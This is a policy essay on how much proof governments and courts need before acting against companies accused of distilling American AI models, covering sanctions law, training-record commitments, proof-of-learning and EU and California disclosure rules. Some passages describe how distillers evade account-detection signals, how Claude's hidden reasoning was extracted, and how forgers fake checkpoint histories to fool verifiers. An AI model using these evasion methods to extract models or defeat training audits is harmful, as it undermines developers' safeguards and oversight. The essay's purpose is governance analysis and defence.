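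A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury makes the decision. It can add a company by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one. A listed company may ask for removal in writing, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. The listing rule allows removal if the company has stopped the conduct and is unlikely to resume it, or if it no longer poses a significant risk. These grounds fit a reformed company better than one that was innocent all along. The rule also does not guarantee the company access to the evidence against it.

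A judge can block a government designation that rests on weak evidence. In 2021 Xiaomi sued the Defense Department for designating it a Chinese military company. The department had relied mainly on Xiaomi's investments in 5G and AI and on a state award to its founder. The judge found this evidence inadequate and blocked the designation, which the department then withdrew. Congress has exempted Entity List decisions from most of the judicial review that Xiaomi used.

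Blocking sanctions are far more severe, because they freeze a company's American assets and bar Americans from dealing with it. The President must first declare a national emergency over a foreign threat or rely on an existing declaration. To sanction a company, officials generally need only reason to believe that it meets the criteria in the President's order. They can use classified evidence that the company never sees, and judges usually defer to them. A laboratory could therefore lose nearly all its American business on weaker proof than Anthropic would need to win a contract claim against it.

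Officials sometimes hold back for reasons other than weak evidence. Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, reported that an interagency panel had approved listing DeepSeek by June, but that the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. Collins (2026), in *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China’s military and intelligence*, reported that the grounds for listing were support for China's military and intelligence services. More proof of distillation would probably not have changed the decision to hold off.

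### What Washington has done so far

The White House memo of 23 April, NSTM-4, set no standard of proof. In it, Kratsios committed the administration to sharing information with American developers, helping them coordinate, developing best practices and exploring ways to hold foreign actors accountable. The Next Web's *White House accuses China of industrial-scale AI model distillation* described NSTM-4 as a policy memo, and the administration announced no sanctions with it. The memo named no companies, but the next day the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn foreign governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

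In June, President Trump gave defence, energy and intelligence officials 120 days to form partnerships with willing companies against "malicious distillation attacks" and other threats. His order, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), includes sharing threat intelligence as one option. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the government had listed no company over distillation by mid-October.

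The most important bill is H.R. 8283, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version by 43 votes to 0 on 22 April (The Lobby, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, 2026). The bill had not become law by mid-November, when Hansen urged Congress to pass it in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026).

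As introduced, the bill would require officials to identify "model extraction attacks" on closed American models and publish a list of the attackers. The definition covers unauthorised extraction to train or improve another model, but officials would not have to show that anyone trained one. They could infer that purpose from the volume and pattern of requests, a focus on particular abilities, the use of several accounts, and timing that matches another model's development.

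All four could also describe an honest evaluation, such as three teams at a laboratory testing a rival's coding ability shortly before releasing their own model. The bill excludes activity that complies with the owner's terms, which would protect an American evaluator that follows them. A Chinese company that evaluates Claude breaks Anthropic's regional ban, so it would have to persuade officials that it did not plan to train on Claude's outputs.

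The section of the bill that creates the public list bars officials from disclosing a developer's confidential information without permission, but it doesn't give a named company a hearing or a way to be removed from the list. Including a short, non-confidential statement of reasons for each entry would be an easy improvement. The bill would also require a vote on adding attackers to the Entity List, but only for attacks after the first assessment. Separately, it would let the President impose blocking sanctions.

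A smaller bipartisan bill from October would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's technical standards body, develop guidance on countering distillation attacks (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). The guidance could include a common way to count exchanges and state confidence, and NIST could write it without anyone first having to decide which company was guilty.

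### Acting before the proof is complete

Requiring strong proof can cause serious harm by delaying action. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) reports that Anthropic's June letter described a campaign that produced 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, an average of 640,000 a day over 45 days. If the campaign had continued at that rate while officials waited six months for better evidence, Alibaba could have collected another 115 million exchanges. Officials could not have undone whatever Qwen had learned from them, particularly once Alibaba had released the weights.

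The best evidence of training is also in China, controlled by the companies with the most to lose from it. If officials may act only once they have training records, a guilty company can protect itself by keeping none. This is a good reason not to require criminal-court proof before every government measure.

D in the formula is only the harm that a measure would prevent, which weakens the case for starting with the severest measures. Uren doubts that government action would prevent much, since resellers serve many paying customers besides the laboratories and would adapt. Suppose a sanction would do an innocent company 1 unit of harm and would prevent 4 units if it stopped a guilty company's distillation completely. The threshold is 20%. If the sanction would stop only a tenth of the distillation, it prevents 0.4 units, and the threshold rises to 71%. Improvements in developers' defences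 also raise the threshold for sanctions, because they leave less distillation for sanctions to stop.

Temporary measures can reasonably rest on less proof because they do less harm when they are wrong. A judge can act on limited evidence to keep a situation from changing for a few weeks, then require more evidence before extending the order. Microsoft used this approach in December 2024, when it sued ten unnamed defendants over the use of stolen credentials to get into its AI services. It got a court's permission to seize a website central to the operation, and after learning more, it publicly identified four of the defendants in February 2025. An AI developer could act against a transfer station in the same way and establish later which laboratory was buying from it.

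Officials could set an Entity List designation to expire, perhaps after 90 days, and renew it only if someone outside the original investigation found that the evidence had improved. Just Security recommends escalating in phases, with clear conditions for lifting the pressure. But even a measure that is easy to cancel legally can do lasting damage. A laboratory that loses a cloud contract for three months may not get it back, and customers who read that it stole a model may never see the correction. Officials could avoid some of that damage by first asking the company specific questions in private, such as which accounts its staff used and whether a named dataset went into a named model. If the company refused to answer even through a neutral examiner, officials would have a fair reason to go further.

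## Records that could show how a model was trained

When officials ask a company whether it trained a particular model on a particular dataset, its answer will be much more convincing if it comes from a record made before the accusation. An accuser needs such records too, because otherwise it could add to its logs or reinterpret them after deciding whom to blame.

### What an accuser can keep

The accuser's main record is its access log. A developer can make the log tamper-evident with a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. Changing one comma gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same one. Each log entry includes the previous entry's fingerprint, and the developer publishes the latest fingerprint every day. If Anthropic later deleted a request from 3 June or inserted an extra one, every fingerprint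 from that point on would change and no longer match the published ones.

A log like this is good evidence of collection. It also helps with attribution when dates matter, as with a request that names a model months before its developer announces it. But it can't show that the developer keeping the log wrote honest entries in the first place. A dishonest developer could open accounts in a rival's name and send itself the requests. Logs from a cloud platform that carried the same traffic would make this fraud much harder.

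The developer should also save a dated copy of each version of the rule it uses to count exchanges. These copies would help explain gaps like the one between Anthropic's two totals for Alibaba.

A dated record of the developer's terms and safeguards would help show whether each request was authorised under the rules in force when it arrived. It should cover the terms of use, regional bans, which models had hidden reasoning, and watermark keys. The watermark dates could also provide evidence about training. If a student model matches a key that the developer first used in October, the student must have learned from text generated in October or later.

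Changing the key every month would date the text more precisely but make the watermark harder to find. If a company collected outputs evenly over a year, each key would mark about 8% of them. The watermark test described earlier did no better than chance when 10% or less of the teacher's text carried the pattern.

A chain of custody lists everyone who copied, moved or analysed the evidence, with the date and the fingerprint of each copy. It doesn't prove any of the five claims in an allegation, but without it the accused company can argue that an analyst left out accounts that didn't fit the allegation when exporting the data. A good chain of custody would also list the other companies that investigators considered and why they ruled them out.

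### What an accused company can keep

A developer can keep a manifest for each model, listing everything that went into it. The manifest should name any base model and each data source, with the source's licence or purchase contract. For each synthetic dataset, it should name the teacher model and the accounts used to access it. It should also describe what the teacher did, because a teacher that only graded the student's work leaves no text in the training data.

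Developers already save copies of a model's weights, called checkpoints, at intervals during training so that they can restart after a failure. If a company keeps its checkpoints and a record of the order in which it used the training data, an examiner can check parts of the manifest against the weights.

Checkpoints also reduce the training needed to build the comparison model that would show distillation's effect. If the company first used the teacher's outputs during fine-tuning, it could go back to the last checkpoint before that stage and repeat only the later training, replacing those outputs with other data. In the earlier example of Kimi K3, that would take days rather than months.

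| Record | Kept by | Claims it can help confirm or refute | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access log | Accuser | Collection, and sometimes attribution | No information about what happened to the replies |
| History of terms, safeguards and watermarks | Accuser | Authorisation, and the timing of training | Useful for training only if the student model shows a datable pattern |
| Chain of custody | Accuser | None directly, but it supports all evidence from the logs | Can't correct a log that was false from the start |
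| Base models | Accused | Training, by explaining an inherited resemblance | Stops at the base model, whose own data may be unknown |
| Data sources and licences | Accused | Collection, authorisation and training | The company can leave a source out |
| Teacher for each synthetic dataset | Accused | Attribution, authorisation and training | The company can name the wrong teacher |
| Checkpoints and training logs | Accused | Training and effect | Large, secret and expensive to check |

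An honest company has a good reason to keep records of how it trained a model, because it can't otherwise prove that it didn't distill or steal another company's model. It might still reasonably worry that the records could be used against it if it is accused. A dishonest company would prefer to keep no records, or to keep a false manifest.

### Committing to the training data

A commitment prevents a company from rewriting its manifest or its data after an accusation. It works as follows:

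1. The company divides the training data into small pieces of equal size, called shards.
2. It adds a secret random number to each shard and computes the fingerprint of the result. The random number stops anyone from guessing what a shard contains and using the fingerprint to confirm the guess.
3. It joins the fingerprints in pairs and computes a fingerprint of each pair. It repeats this with the results until one fingerprint, the root, remains.
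4. It publishes the root, with a reliable date, before releasing the model.
5. In a dispute, it opens only the shards that an examiner asks for.

Suppose there are eight shards and the examiner asks for the third. The company hands over that shard, its random number, the fingerprint of the fourth shard, the joint fingerprint of the first two and the joint fingerprint of the last four. The examiner recomputes the root from these and compares it with the published one. If the company has changed even one character of the third shard, the roots will not match. The examiner learns nothing about the contents of the other seven shards.

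The method suits very large datasets. If a company splits 20 billion tokens of fine-tuning data, about as many as in Olmo 3's set, into roughly a million shards, each shard contains about 19,000 tokens. To open one, the company provides the shard, its random number and 20 fingerprints. The random number and fingerprints together take up less than a kilobyte. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) suggested a tree of this kind so that a developer would have to reveal only the data an examiner needs.

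The company should also publish a fingerprint of the finished model's weights with the root. Otherwise it could later claim that the root belonged to a different model. For a model with public weights, such as K3, anyone could check that fingerprint against the released files.

### How many shards to open

The examiner should pick shards at random, and only after the company has published the root. If a share f of the shards contains forbidden data, the chance that n random shards include at least one of them is

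1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1% of the shards contain forbidden data and the examiner opens 300 at random, the chance of finding at least one that does is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. Finding nothing in 300 shards is therefore good evidence that fewer than 1% of the shards contain any forbidden data, but poor evidence that none do.

| Share of shards with forbidden data | Chance that 300 samples find any | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
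|---|---|---|
| 20% | Almost 100% | 14 |
| 1% | 95% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 26% | About 3,000 |
| 0.0133% | 4% | About 22,500 |

The first and last rows could describe the same 4 billion tokens of Claude's text. Those tokens would make up 20% of a 20-billion-token fine-tuning set but only 0.0133% of a 30-trillion-token pre-training set. An examiner who sampled 300 shards from all the data together would almost certainly miss them. The company should therefore commit to each stage of training separately, so that the examiner can concentrate on fine-tuning, where a few billion tokens matter most.

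The formula also assumes that the examiner recognises forbidden data. If the company has removed every mention of Claude, a transcript from Claude may look like one from any other model. If 1% of the shards are forbidden and the examiner can recognise only half of those, the chance of finding one in 300 samples is 78%. Comparing the opened shards with the accuser's logs would catch exact copies, but a company that rewrote the text would probably avoid a match.

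### Data left out of the commitment

The sampling can check only data that the company committed to. A company could commit to a million clean shards, train on another 10,000 that it never mentioned, and still pass an audit that opened all million committed shards.

*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), which proposes a public trust to supply training data, describes the same problem. A developer could train a model on data it had scraped privately, then train it again on the trust's data and present only the second stage.

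Courts face incomplete lists too. Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful* describes a copyright hearing at which a federal judge questioned Meta's list of the magazines used to train its AI. Meta had identified nine issues from a 17-year period, and the judge said the idea that it had used only nine "seems rather fanciful to me". The judge could doubt the list because it looked implausibly short, but a list of a million shards with 10,000 missing would not raise that suspicion.

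### Checking the data against checkpoints

An examiner can look for missing data by testing whether the declared data could have produced the model. The method began as a way to prove ownership. *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) proposed that developers save checkpoints during training, along with the data and settings used between them. A verifier would repeat the training from one checkpoint and see whether it led to the next one. A thief who had copied only the finished weights would lack this record and, the researchers argued, could not fake it with less computation than training required.

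Chips and software introduce small random differences, so the verifier never arrives at exactly the same weights and has to accept any that are close enough. In an early attack, a forger placed false checkpoints along a straight line from a chosen starting point to the stolen weights. If the checkpoints were close enough together, each step fell within the verifier's tolerance.

Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, found that this attack depended on lax verification settings. One experiment with the attack placed checkpoints 100 training steps apart and let the weights differ by 10%, and a verifier could defeat it by requiring shorter gaps. Fang and colleagues then devised attacks that needed less computation and worked across different settings. Some of them had helped propose proof-of-learning, so they had no obvious reason to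 exaggerate its faults.

They also exploited the verifiers' practice of saving money by repeating only the training steps that produced the largest changes between checkpoints. Verifiers assume that forged histories contain unusually large jumps. A forger who knows this can control which steps the verifier repeats and ensure those steps are genuine. Fang and colleagues concluded that nobody could prove such a scheme secure without a better theory of how neural networks learn. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed a forgery-resistant version as an unsolved problem.

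#### Tests based on memorisation

An accused developer is a more dangerous forger than a thief, because it has already paid for the real training run and can spend just as much on faking another. Choi and colleagues set out to detect any forger with realistic resources. They relied on the fact that a model predicts text it has just trained on a little better than similar text it has never seen. For a piece of text d and a checkpoint W, they measured

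M(d, W) = average loss on unseen text − loss on d

where loss is the model's prediction error. When they trained GPT-2 models, M was highest at the checkpoint immediately after the model had seen the text, then gradually fell. False checkpoints on a straight line lacked this pattern. The pattern also revealed when someone had joined the histories of two different training runs, and when a developer had skipped much of the data it claimed to have used.

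They also proposed fixing the order of the training data in advance. The developer computes a fingerprint of the whole dataset and uses it to generate the model's random starting weights and a random order for the data. Replacing one document would change the fingerprint and therefore the entire order. A company that trained on Claude's text and later substituted a clean dataset would have to show checkpoints that matched the clean dataset's order, but its real checkpoints would match the original order.

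These tests add about 1.3% to the computation used in the original run, not counting any training that the verifier repeats. Choi and colleagues describe them as heuristics and offer no proof of security. The tests had the most trouble detecting training on extra data, the deception that matters most here. In one experiment, the researchers secretly increased the data between two checkpoints by 50%, or added 5% of computer code from another source. The memorisation test found nothing because the verifier did not know which extra texts to test. Repeating the training revealed the additions, but the researchers warn that modest additions in a few places could still escape detection.

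In a distillation dispute, however, the verifier may know which texts to test, because the accuser has logged them. With Moonshot's checkpoints, an examiner could repeat the comparison suggested earlier at each stage of K3's training, measuring the model's loss on the exchanges attributed to Moonshot and on similar ones from other customers. If the loss on both sets is 1.20 at the fortieth checkpoint, and the loss on the suspected exchanges alone falls to 1.05 at the forty-first, Moonshot probably trained on them between those two checkpoints. Nobody seems to have tried this in a distillation case, and it would probably fail if the developer had thoroughly rewritten the exchanges before training on them.

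An examiner could also look for extra data by repeating the whole fine-tuning stage instead of a few sampled parts. Under the earlier assumptions, repeating 20 billion tokens of fine-tuning on a model of K3's size would take a thousand chips about ten days. The examiner would need hardware similar to Moonshot's, but extra data would be harder to hide.

#### The right text with the wrong teacher

Repeating the training exactly would confirm only which text the model was trained on. If a company labeled Claude's answers as its own model's, the repeated run would still match, because the weights depend on the text, not on who wrote it. An examiner could ask the company to regenerate a random sample of the answers with the model it named. If that model wrote them and the company saved the model's weights and random seeds, most of the text should come out the same.

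Reinforcement learning is harder to check. Choi and colleagues say that their protocol does not apply to it, since the training data don't exist until the student makes its attempts. A company could record every attempt and score and commit to them each day. But if Claude supplied the scores and the company credited an in-house model, the record would not show it. The examiner could have the in-house model regrade a sample, and large differences from the recorded scores would be suspicious.

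#### Recent cryptographic methods

Newer methods use zero-knowledge proofs, which let one party prove a statement without revealing the data behind it. A full proof of training would settle which data went into a model, but producing one is far too slow. Liang, Guo and colleagues report in *zkLLMPoT* (2026) that an earlier system, Kaizen, took about 15 minutes to prove each training step of an image-recognition network. At that speed, proving the 18,000 steps of Choi and colleagues' small GPT-2 run would take about six months.

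Researchers have therefore tried to prove narrower claims. *ZKPROV* (2025) ties a model to datasets that an authority has signed, without proving every training step. A hospital could use this to check that a model had learned from approved medical records. In a distillation dispute, proving that a model was trained on approved data would be much less useful than proving that it was trained on no other data. *PoTS* (2025) checks training steps to detect backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that someone has planted in a model.

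In Liang and colleagues' method, the developer commits to the finished weights, an auditor then chooses test texts, and the developer proves how well the committed model predicts them. The developer does not have to prove how the model was trained. In benchmarks that covered the main operations of a model, proofs took 41 to 59 seconds for models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one of 13 billion. Checking a proof took less than half a second.

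The method could help with models whose weights are secret, though it can't show what data a model learned from. Liang and colleagues note that an unusually low loss on a text is a common sign that a model has memorised it. An accuser could choose logged exchanges as the test texts, and the accused company could prove its model's loss on them without handing over the weights. The company would need to commit to a model before seeing the texts, because otherwise it could retrain the model to hide the resemblance.

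### What European law asks

The European Union already requires some developers to name a teacher model, meaning one whose outputs they used to train their own. Under the AI Act, every company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market must publish a summary of the content used to train it, even if the model has an open licence. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the form for this summary. The Commission gives distillation as one reason for the rule, saying the information may help companies "better understand how their data and models have been used".

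The section on synthetic data covers training a model "directly on the outputs of another AI model, in particular through model distillation", as well as feedback from an AI model during reinforcement learning. The company must name any teacher model that is on the market and link to that model's summary, if there is one. For other models, including its own unreleased ones, it must provide some information, such as a general description of their training data if known and relevant. It doesn't have to say how much text each teacher produced.

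Under this wording, a company could train on a rival's outputs without naming the rival. The table shows how the wording applies to several kinds of alleged conduct.

| Conduct | Part of the EU form | Must the company name Claude? |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on Claude's answers to its own prompts | Synthetic data | Yes |
| Used Claude to grade its model's attempts | Synthetic data | Probably |
| Used Claude to clean up existing data | Outside the synthetic data section | Probably not |
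| Bought ready-made Claude transcripts from a vendor | Private data from third parties | Apparently not, though it must describe the data in general terms |
| Downloaded a public collection of Claude transcripts | Public datasets | No, though it must name the dataset if it is large |
| Used Claude to write training software | None | No |

The exclusion for cleaning could matter for Zhipu, which allegedly used Claude to clean up reasoning traces. If Zhipu trained on those traces, it would still have to name the model that first produced them. The entry for purchased transcripts could matter for SenseTime. A company's synthetic data section must include synthetic data that a third party creates on its behalf, but a vendor that collected conversations before it had a buyer could argue that it was working for itself. A public dataset counts as large only if it exceeds 3% of all the public data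 of its type used in training, and few collections of transcripts would.

The duty began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. Companies have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for models on the market before the duty began. If the duty covers DeepSeek's original R1, its summary is not due until then, and DeepSeek could leave gaps if it explains that the information is no longer available or too burdensome to recover. A model released in July 2026, such as Kimi K3, needs a summary from the day it enters the EU market.

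The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office can check whether a company has filled in the form correctly, but does not check whether particular content went into a model. It would probably need a complaint, a leak or a lawsuit to discover that a company had left Claude out of its summary. Still, a false summary would be a simpler case for European officials than theft. They would have to prove that the company used Claude's outputs without saying so, but not that it broke Anthropic's terms or that the outputs improved the model.

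### What California law asks

California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems to post a high-level summary of their training data on their websites. It applies to systems that are available to the public in California, free or paid, if the developer released or substantially modified them since the start of 2022. AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024), an online copy of the law, lists 12 topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, whether the developer bought or licensed them, and when it collected the data and first used them. A later amendment, reproduced in AGORA's *California AB-1170, SEC. 35 (Generative AI Training Data Documentation 2025)*, did not change the topics.

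The twelfth topic is whether the developer used "synthetic data generation". A developer can answer yes without naming the teacher model or explaining why it needed the data. The law defines the term as using "seed data" to create artificial data with some of the same statistical characteristics. A company could argue that Claude's answers to new questions don't fit this definition, though it might still have to list Claude or Anthropic as a source.

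The summaries can be very general. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that OpenAI grouped the data for all its systems into broad categories, one of which was synthetic data. A reader would learn almost nothing from these categories about whether OpenAI had trained a particular model on Kimi's outputs. The American accusers therefore disclose little about their own teacher models that an accused company could check.

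The law sets no penalties of its own, but Popular AI reports that the state could probably enforce it through California's Unfair Competition Law. The law exempts systems used only for security or for flying aircraft, and systems made for national security that are available only to federal agencies. It has no general exemption for small companies or open models.

Elon Musk's AI company xAI is challenging AB 2013, arguing that the law violates free speech and threatens the company's trade secrets. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reported in March that a judge had declined to suspend the law while the case continued. An appeals court heard xAI's challenge to that decision on 18 November and had not ruled by 28 November, so the law remains in force. LawAI warns that xAI's arguments, if successful, would also call into question other AI transparency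 laws, including California's SB 53.

### Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5

A dispute in March 2026 over Cursor's Composer 2 model ended quickly because Cursor and Moonshot both knew the relevant facts and were willing to state them. Cursor, an American company that makes an AI coding tool, had launched the model without saying that it was built from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*, Cursor confirmed the connection after users spotted references to Kimi and pressed the company for an explanation.

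Cursor made Composer 2 by further training Kimi K2.5's weights, so the case concerned the origin of the weights, not distillation. In a statement posted on 20 March and reproduced by Willison (2026), Moonshot's Kimi account said it was "proud to see Kimi-k2.5 provide the foundation" and that Cursor had access through another company, Fireworks AI, under "an authorized commercial partnership". Dataconomy reported that Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger called the failure to mention Kimi "a miss".

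Cursor's admission was good evidence of the model's origin because the company had little to gain from making it. Moonshot's statement was even better evidence that the use was authorised, because Moonshot was the party entitled to complain. In most distillation disputes, the teacher model's owner is the accuser, and the accused company has good reason to say nothing.

Lee Robinson, an executive at Cursor, said that only about a quarter of the computing power behind Composer 2 went into the base model and that the rest went into Cursor's own training. Outsiders would need training logs to check that figure. Even if it is correct, the base model could account for much more or much less than a quarter of Composer 2's ability. Outsiders can measure the effect of Cursor's training more directly by giving the same tests to Composer 2 and its base model, Kimi K2.5, but distillation disputes rarely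 allow such a comparison.

Cursor could have prevented the dispute with one line in a manifest naming Kimi K2.5 as the base of Composer 2. The EU form has a "Model dependencies" field where a company that modifies another developer's model names the original. The Commission's guidelines generally require this when the new training uses more than a third as much computing power as the original training. By Robinson's figure, Cursor used about three times as much as the original. If Composer 2 was on the EU market, Cursor therefore probably had to name Kimi K2.5 at launch, although the AI Office could not yet have fined it for failing to.

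Cursor has since documented the base model for Composer 2. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) states "We extend Kimi K2.5" and describes further pre-training on a large, mostly code dataset, followed by reinforcement learning. Rush also names Kimi K2.5 as the base in *A technical report on Composer 2*, a post on Cursor's website.

Naming the base model doesn't reveal the training data. Cursor can record that it started from Kimi K2.5, but only Moonshot can record which teacher models, if any, contributed to Kimi K2.5. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that the next version, Composer 2.5, used the same base and that Cursor did not disclose the extra pre-training and fine-tuning data. Customers therefore know whose weights Cursor started from, but not whether any of the data it added came from a rival's model.

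## Reasons to keep evidence secret, and how far they go

Cursor and Moonshot could settle the Composer 2 dispute in public because the facts slightly embarrassed Cursor and hurt nobody. In most distillation disputes, both sides have records that could do real damage if they published them. The argument for secrecy has four premises:

1. Publishing detection signals teaches distillers how to avoid detection.
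2. Account logs contain users' private conversations.
3. Partners and intelligence sources may stop helping, or come to harm, if an accuser reveals them.
4. Training recipes are trade secrets, so the accused can't publish their records either.

Each premise is true of some evidence. But some partial disclosure can usually avoid the harm and still tell readers something useful, so the premises usually don't justify keeping all the evidence secret.

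### Detection signals

Suppose Anthropic links a group of accounts because their software sends the same unusual version number. If Anthropic publishes this, the operator can quickly change the number. Anthropic then has to rely on cruder signals and will flag more honest customers by mistake. OpenAI may have had a similar worry when it declined to explain its attribution to Moonshot "for security reasons".

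But operators also learn from bans. An operator could open 100 accounts, pay for half with virtual cards and half with ordinary ones, and wait. If the developer bans 45 of the first group and 5 of the second, the operator has found a signal without reading any report. Secrecy slows this process, which is valuable during a campaign but much less so after the developer has banned the accounts and the distillers have moved on. A developer could therefore keep a signal secret while it works and publish it once it stops. More than nine months after its February accusations, Anthropic could probably publish some of the signals behind them.

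Anthropic already accepts some of this risk. In September it outlined how Moonshot and DeepSeek had recovered Claude's hidden reasoning, while it was still "introducing new methods" to stop them. In the same report, it published an online handle used by a suspected Russian spy and the names of the group's malware. Saying what kind of detail matched Moonshot's senior staff, such as an email address or a username, seems no riskier. Anthropic has a better reason to withhold the names of those staff, since someone could have put an innocent person's name in the metadata.

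### Users' conversations

A fraudster's logs can be sensitive because they contain other people's private information. In the dating-app fraud that Anthropic described in September, more than 4,700 AI personas talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. Some users told the personas about serious illness or acute distress. Publishing those conversations to prove the fraud would harm the victims again.

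An accuser can publish daily totals of requests and active accounts, and statistics from a random sample of exchanges, without showing anyone's words. If Anthropic randomly drew 1,000 of the 151 million exchanges it attributes to Alibaba, and 900 contained the fixed instruction to write out Claude's reasoning, the true share would be 90%, give or take about 2 percentage points.

Publishing the instruction would raise few privacy concerns, because Alibaba's operators presumably wrote it and it contains no customer's data. Other distillers might copy it, but Anthropic could delay publication until the instruction no longer works.

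Redaction is less reliable. Suppose one exchange in ten contains a name, password or other private detail, and software removes 99.9% of them. A release of a million exchanges would still expose about 100 of these details. Even with the name removed, a colleague may recognise the writer from the context. If readers need to see whole exchanges, an accuser should release a few dozen that people have checked by hand, preferably with the users' permission.

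### Partners and intelligence sources

Companies may stop sharing information if their partners publish it. But Anthropic could say how many partners supported each of its February attributions, and whether those partners had reached their own conclusions before seeing Anthropic's. Readers need that information to judge whether the findings are independent, and it reveals little about anyone's methods. The United States has so few large developers that even the phrase "another developer" might identify a partner, so Anthropic should ask its partners' permission first.

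An informant inside a Chinese laboratory would have far more to lose. If US officials said that an employee had told them about Kimi K3's training, Moonshot would start looking for that employee. The officials could instead say only that they had evidence independent of Anthropic's logs, which could mean an informant, an intercepted message or a cloud company's records. Even that would narrow the possible sources, so officials might reasonably refuse to say it.

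Kratsios wrote in July that Moonshot had built an internal platform for distillation, but he gave readers no way to judge the claim. He had still taken a similar risk by publishing it, because if it was true and only 40 engineers knew about the platform, Moonshot had a short list of suspects.

### Training recipes

A rival could learn a lot from which datasets a developer chose, in what proportions it mixed them and how it filtered them, so Moonshot has good reason not to publish these details for K3. But whether it trained K3 on outputs from Claude Fable 5 is a much narrower question. If the answer is no, rivals learn almost nothing about how Moonshot trained K3. If it is yes, they learn that Moonshot found Fable useful as a teacher, which they could have guessed. The admission might expose Moonshot to sanctions or a lawsuit, but that is a different objection from losing a trade secret.

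But a competitor that asked 50 narrow questions about 50 datasets would learn much of what the company trained on. An accuser should therefore ask only about its own models and the specific student models it alleges the company trained on their outputs.

#### xAI's challenge to AB 2013

A California case has begun to test how far trade-secret law protects information about training data. In December 2025, xAI sued to block AB 2013, the state's training-data disclosure law. The company argued that datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). Its request for an injunction said the law "hands competitors a roadmap", as quoted in Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*.

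The trade-secret claim relies on the Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause, which bars the government from taking private property without compensation. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI’s Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, doubted that the claim would succeed. A developer with a new way of filtering data can keep the method secret while disclosing that it filters its data. Hattingh also pointed out that AB 2013 has no exception for trade secrets, so a company can't leave out a real secret that falls within the law's categories.

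On 4 March 2026, federal judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues. He accepted that datasets could be trade secrets but found xAI's claim too general (PPC Land, 2026). xAI had not alleged that its datasets were unique or unusually large, or that its cleaning methods were distinctive. It also acknowledged in its complaint that many AI companies use overlapping datasets. The day after suing, xAI had published a short summary of its training data that it said revealed no trade secrets.

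xAI's free-speech argument fared better. PPC Land reports that the judge saw a "distinct possibility" that it would succeed, though xAI needed to show that success was likely. On appeal, xAI argued that the only interest California had asserted was "consumer curiosity", which is not enough to justify compelled speech (MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026)). California replied that the summaries help customers choose between products, which makes them "classic commercial speech", a category that US law protects less strongly (MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026)).

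The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes an argument, made in a brief supporting the state, that large developers control what the public can learn about their systems. In another brief, AI researchers argued that undisclosed training data can conceal benchmark contamination, in which a model has trained on the questions used to test it (MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026)). Contamination would make it harder to estimate how much distillation improved a model.

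According to Popular AI, xAI argued in September that even a partial list of sources could show rivals what data to collect. At the November hearing, appeals judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The March decision remains the latest ruling on the law.

That decision doesn't settle whether the name of a teacher model can be a trade secret, because AB 2013 does not clearly require developers to name one. But the judge's demand for specifics would be useful in distillation disputes. Under that standard, if Moonshot refused to say whether it trained K3 on Fable's outputs, it would have to explain which secret a yes or no would reveal. An accuser that withholds details for security reasons should likewise say what harm disclosing each one could cause.

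xAI might itself benefit from a stricter disclosure law. The US agencies listed its Grok 4 among the models that DeepSeek distilled, and a rule requiring developers to name their teachers could help xAI check that claim.

### Why an accuser's word is not enough

Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and supports tighter export controls on chips. In its February statement, Anthropic wrote that those companies' rapid advances "depend in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models". Anthropic offered the least evidence for this claim, which would do the most to support its policy position.

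A conflict of interest can make an accusation less reliable even if nobody lies. Suppose an accuser would name a guilty company 90% of the time and an innocent one 5% of the time. For a reader who initially thinks there is a 10% chance the company is guilty, the accusation raises that probability to about 67%. If commercial or political pressure makes the accuser less careful, so that it would name an innocent company 20% of the time, the same accusation raises the probability to only about 33%. Readers can't tell how careful the accuser was unless they see some of the evidence.

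Anthropic also has reasons to be careful. A false accusation that came to light would damage its credibility with officials and customers. By saying that Alibaba obtained over 151 million exchanges, it also admitted that its defences had failed on a large scale. But a large total strengthens its case for government action.

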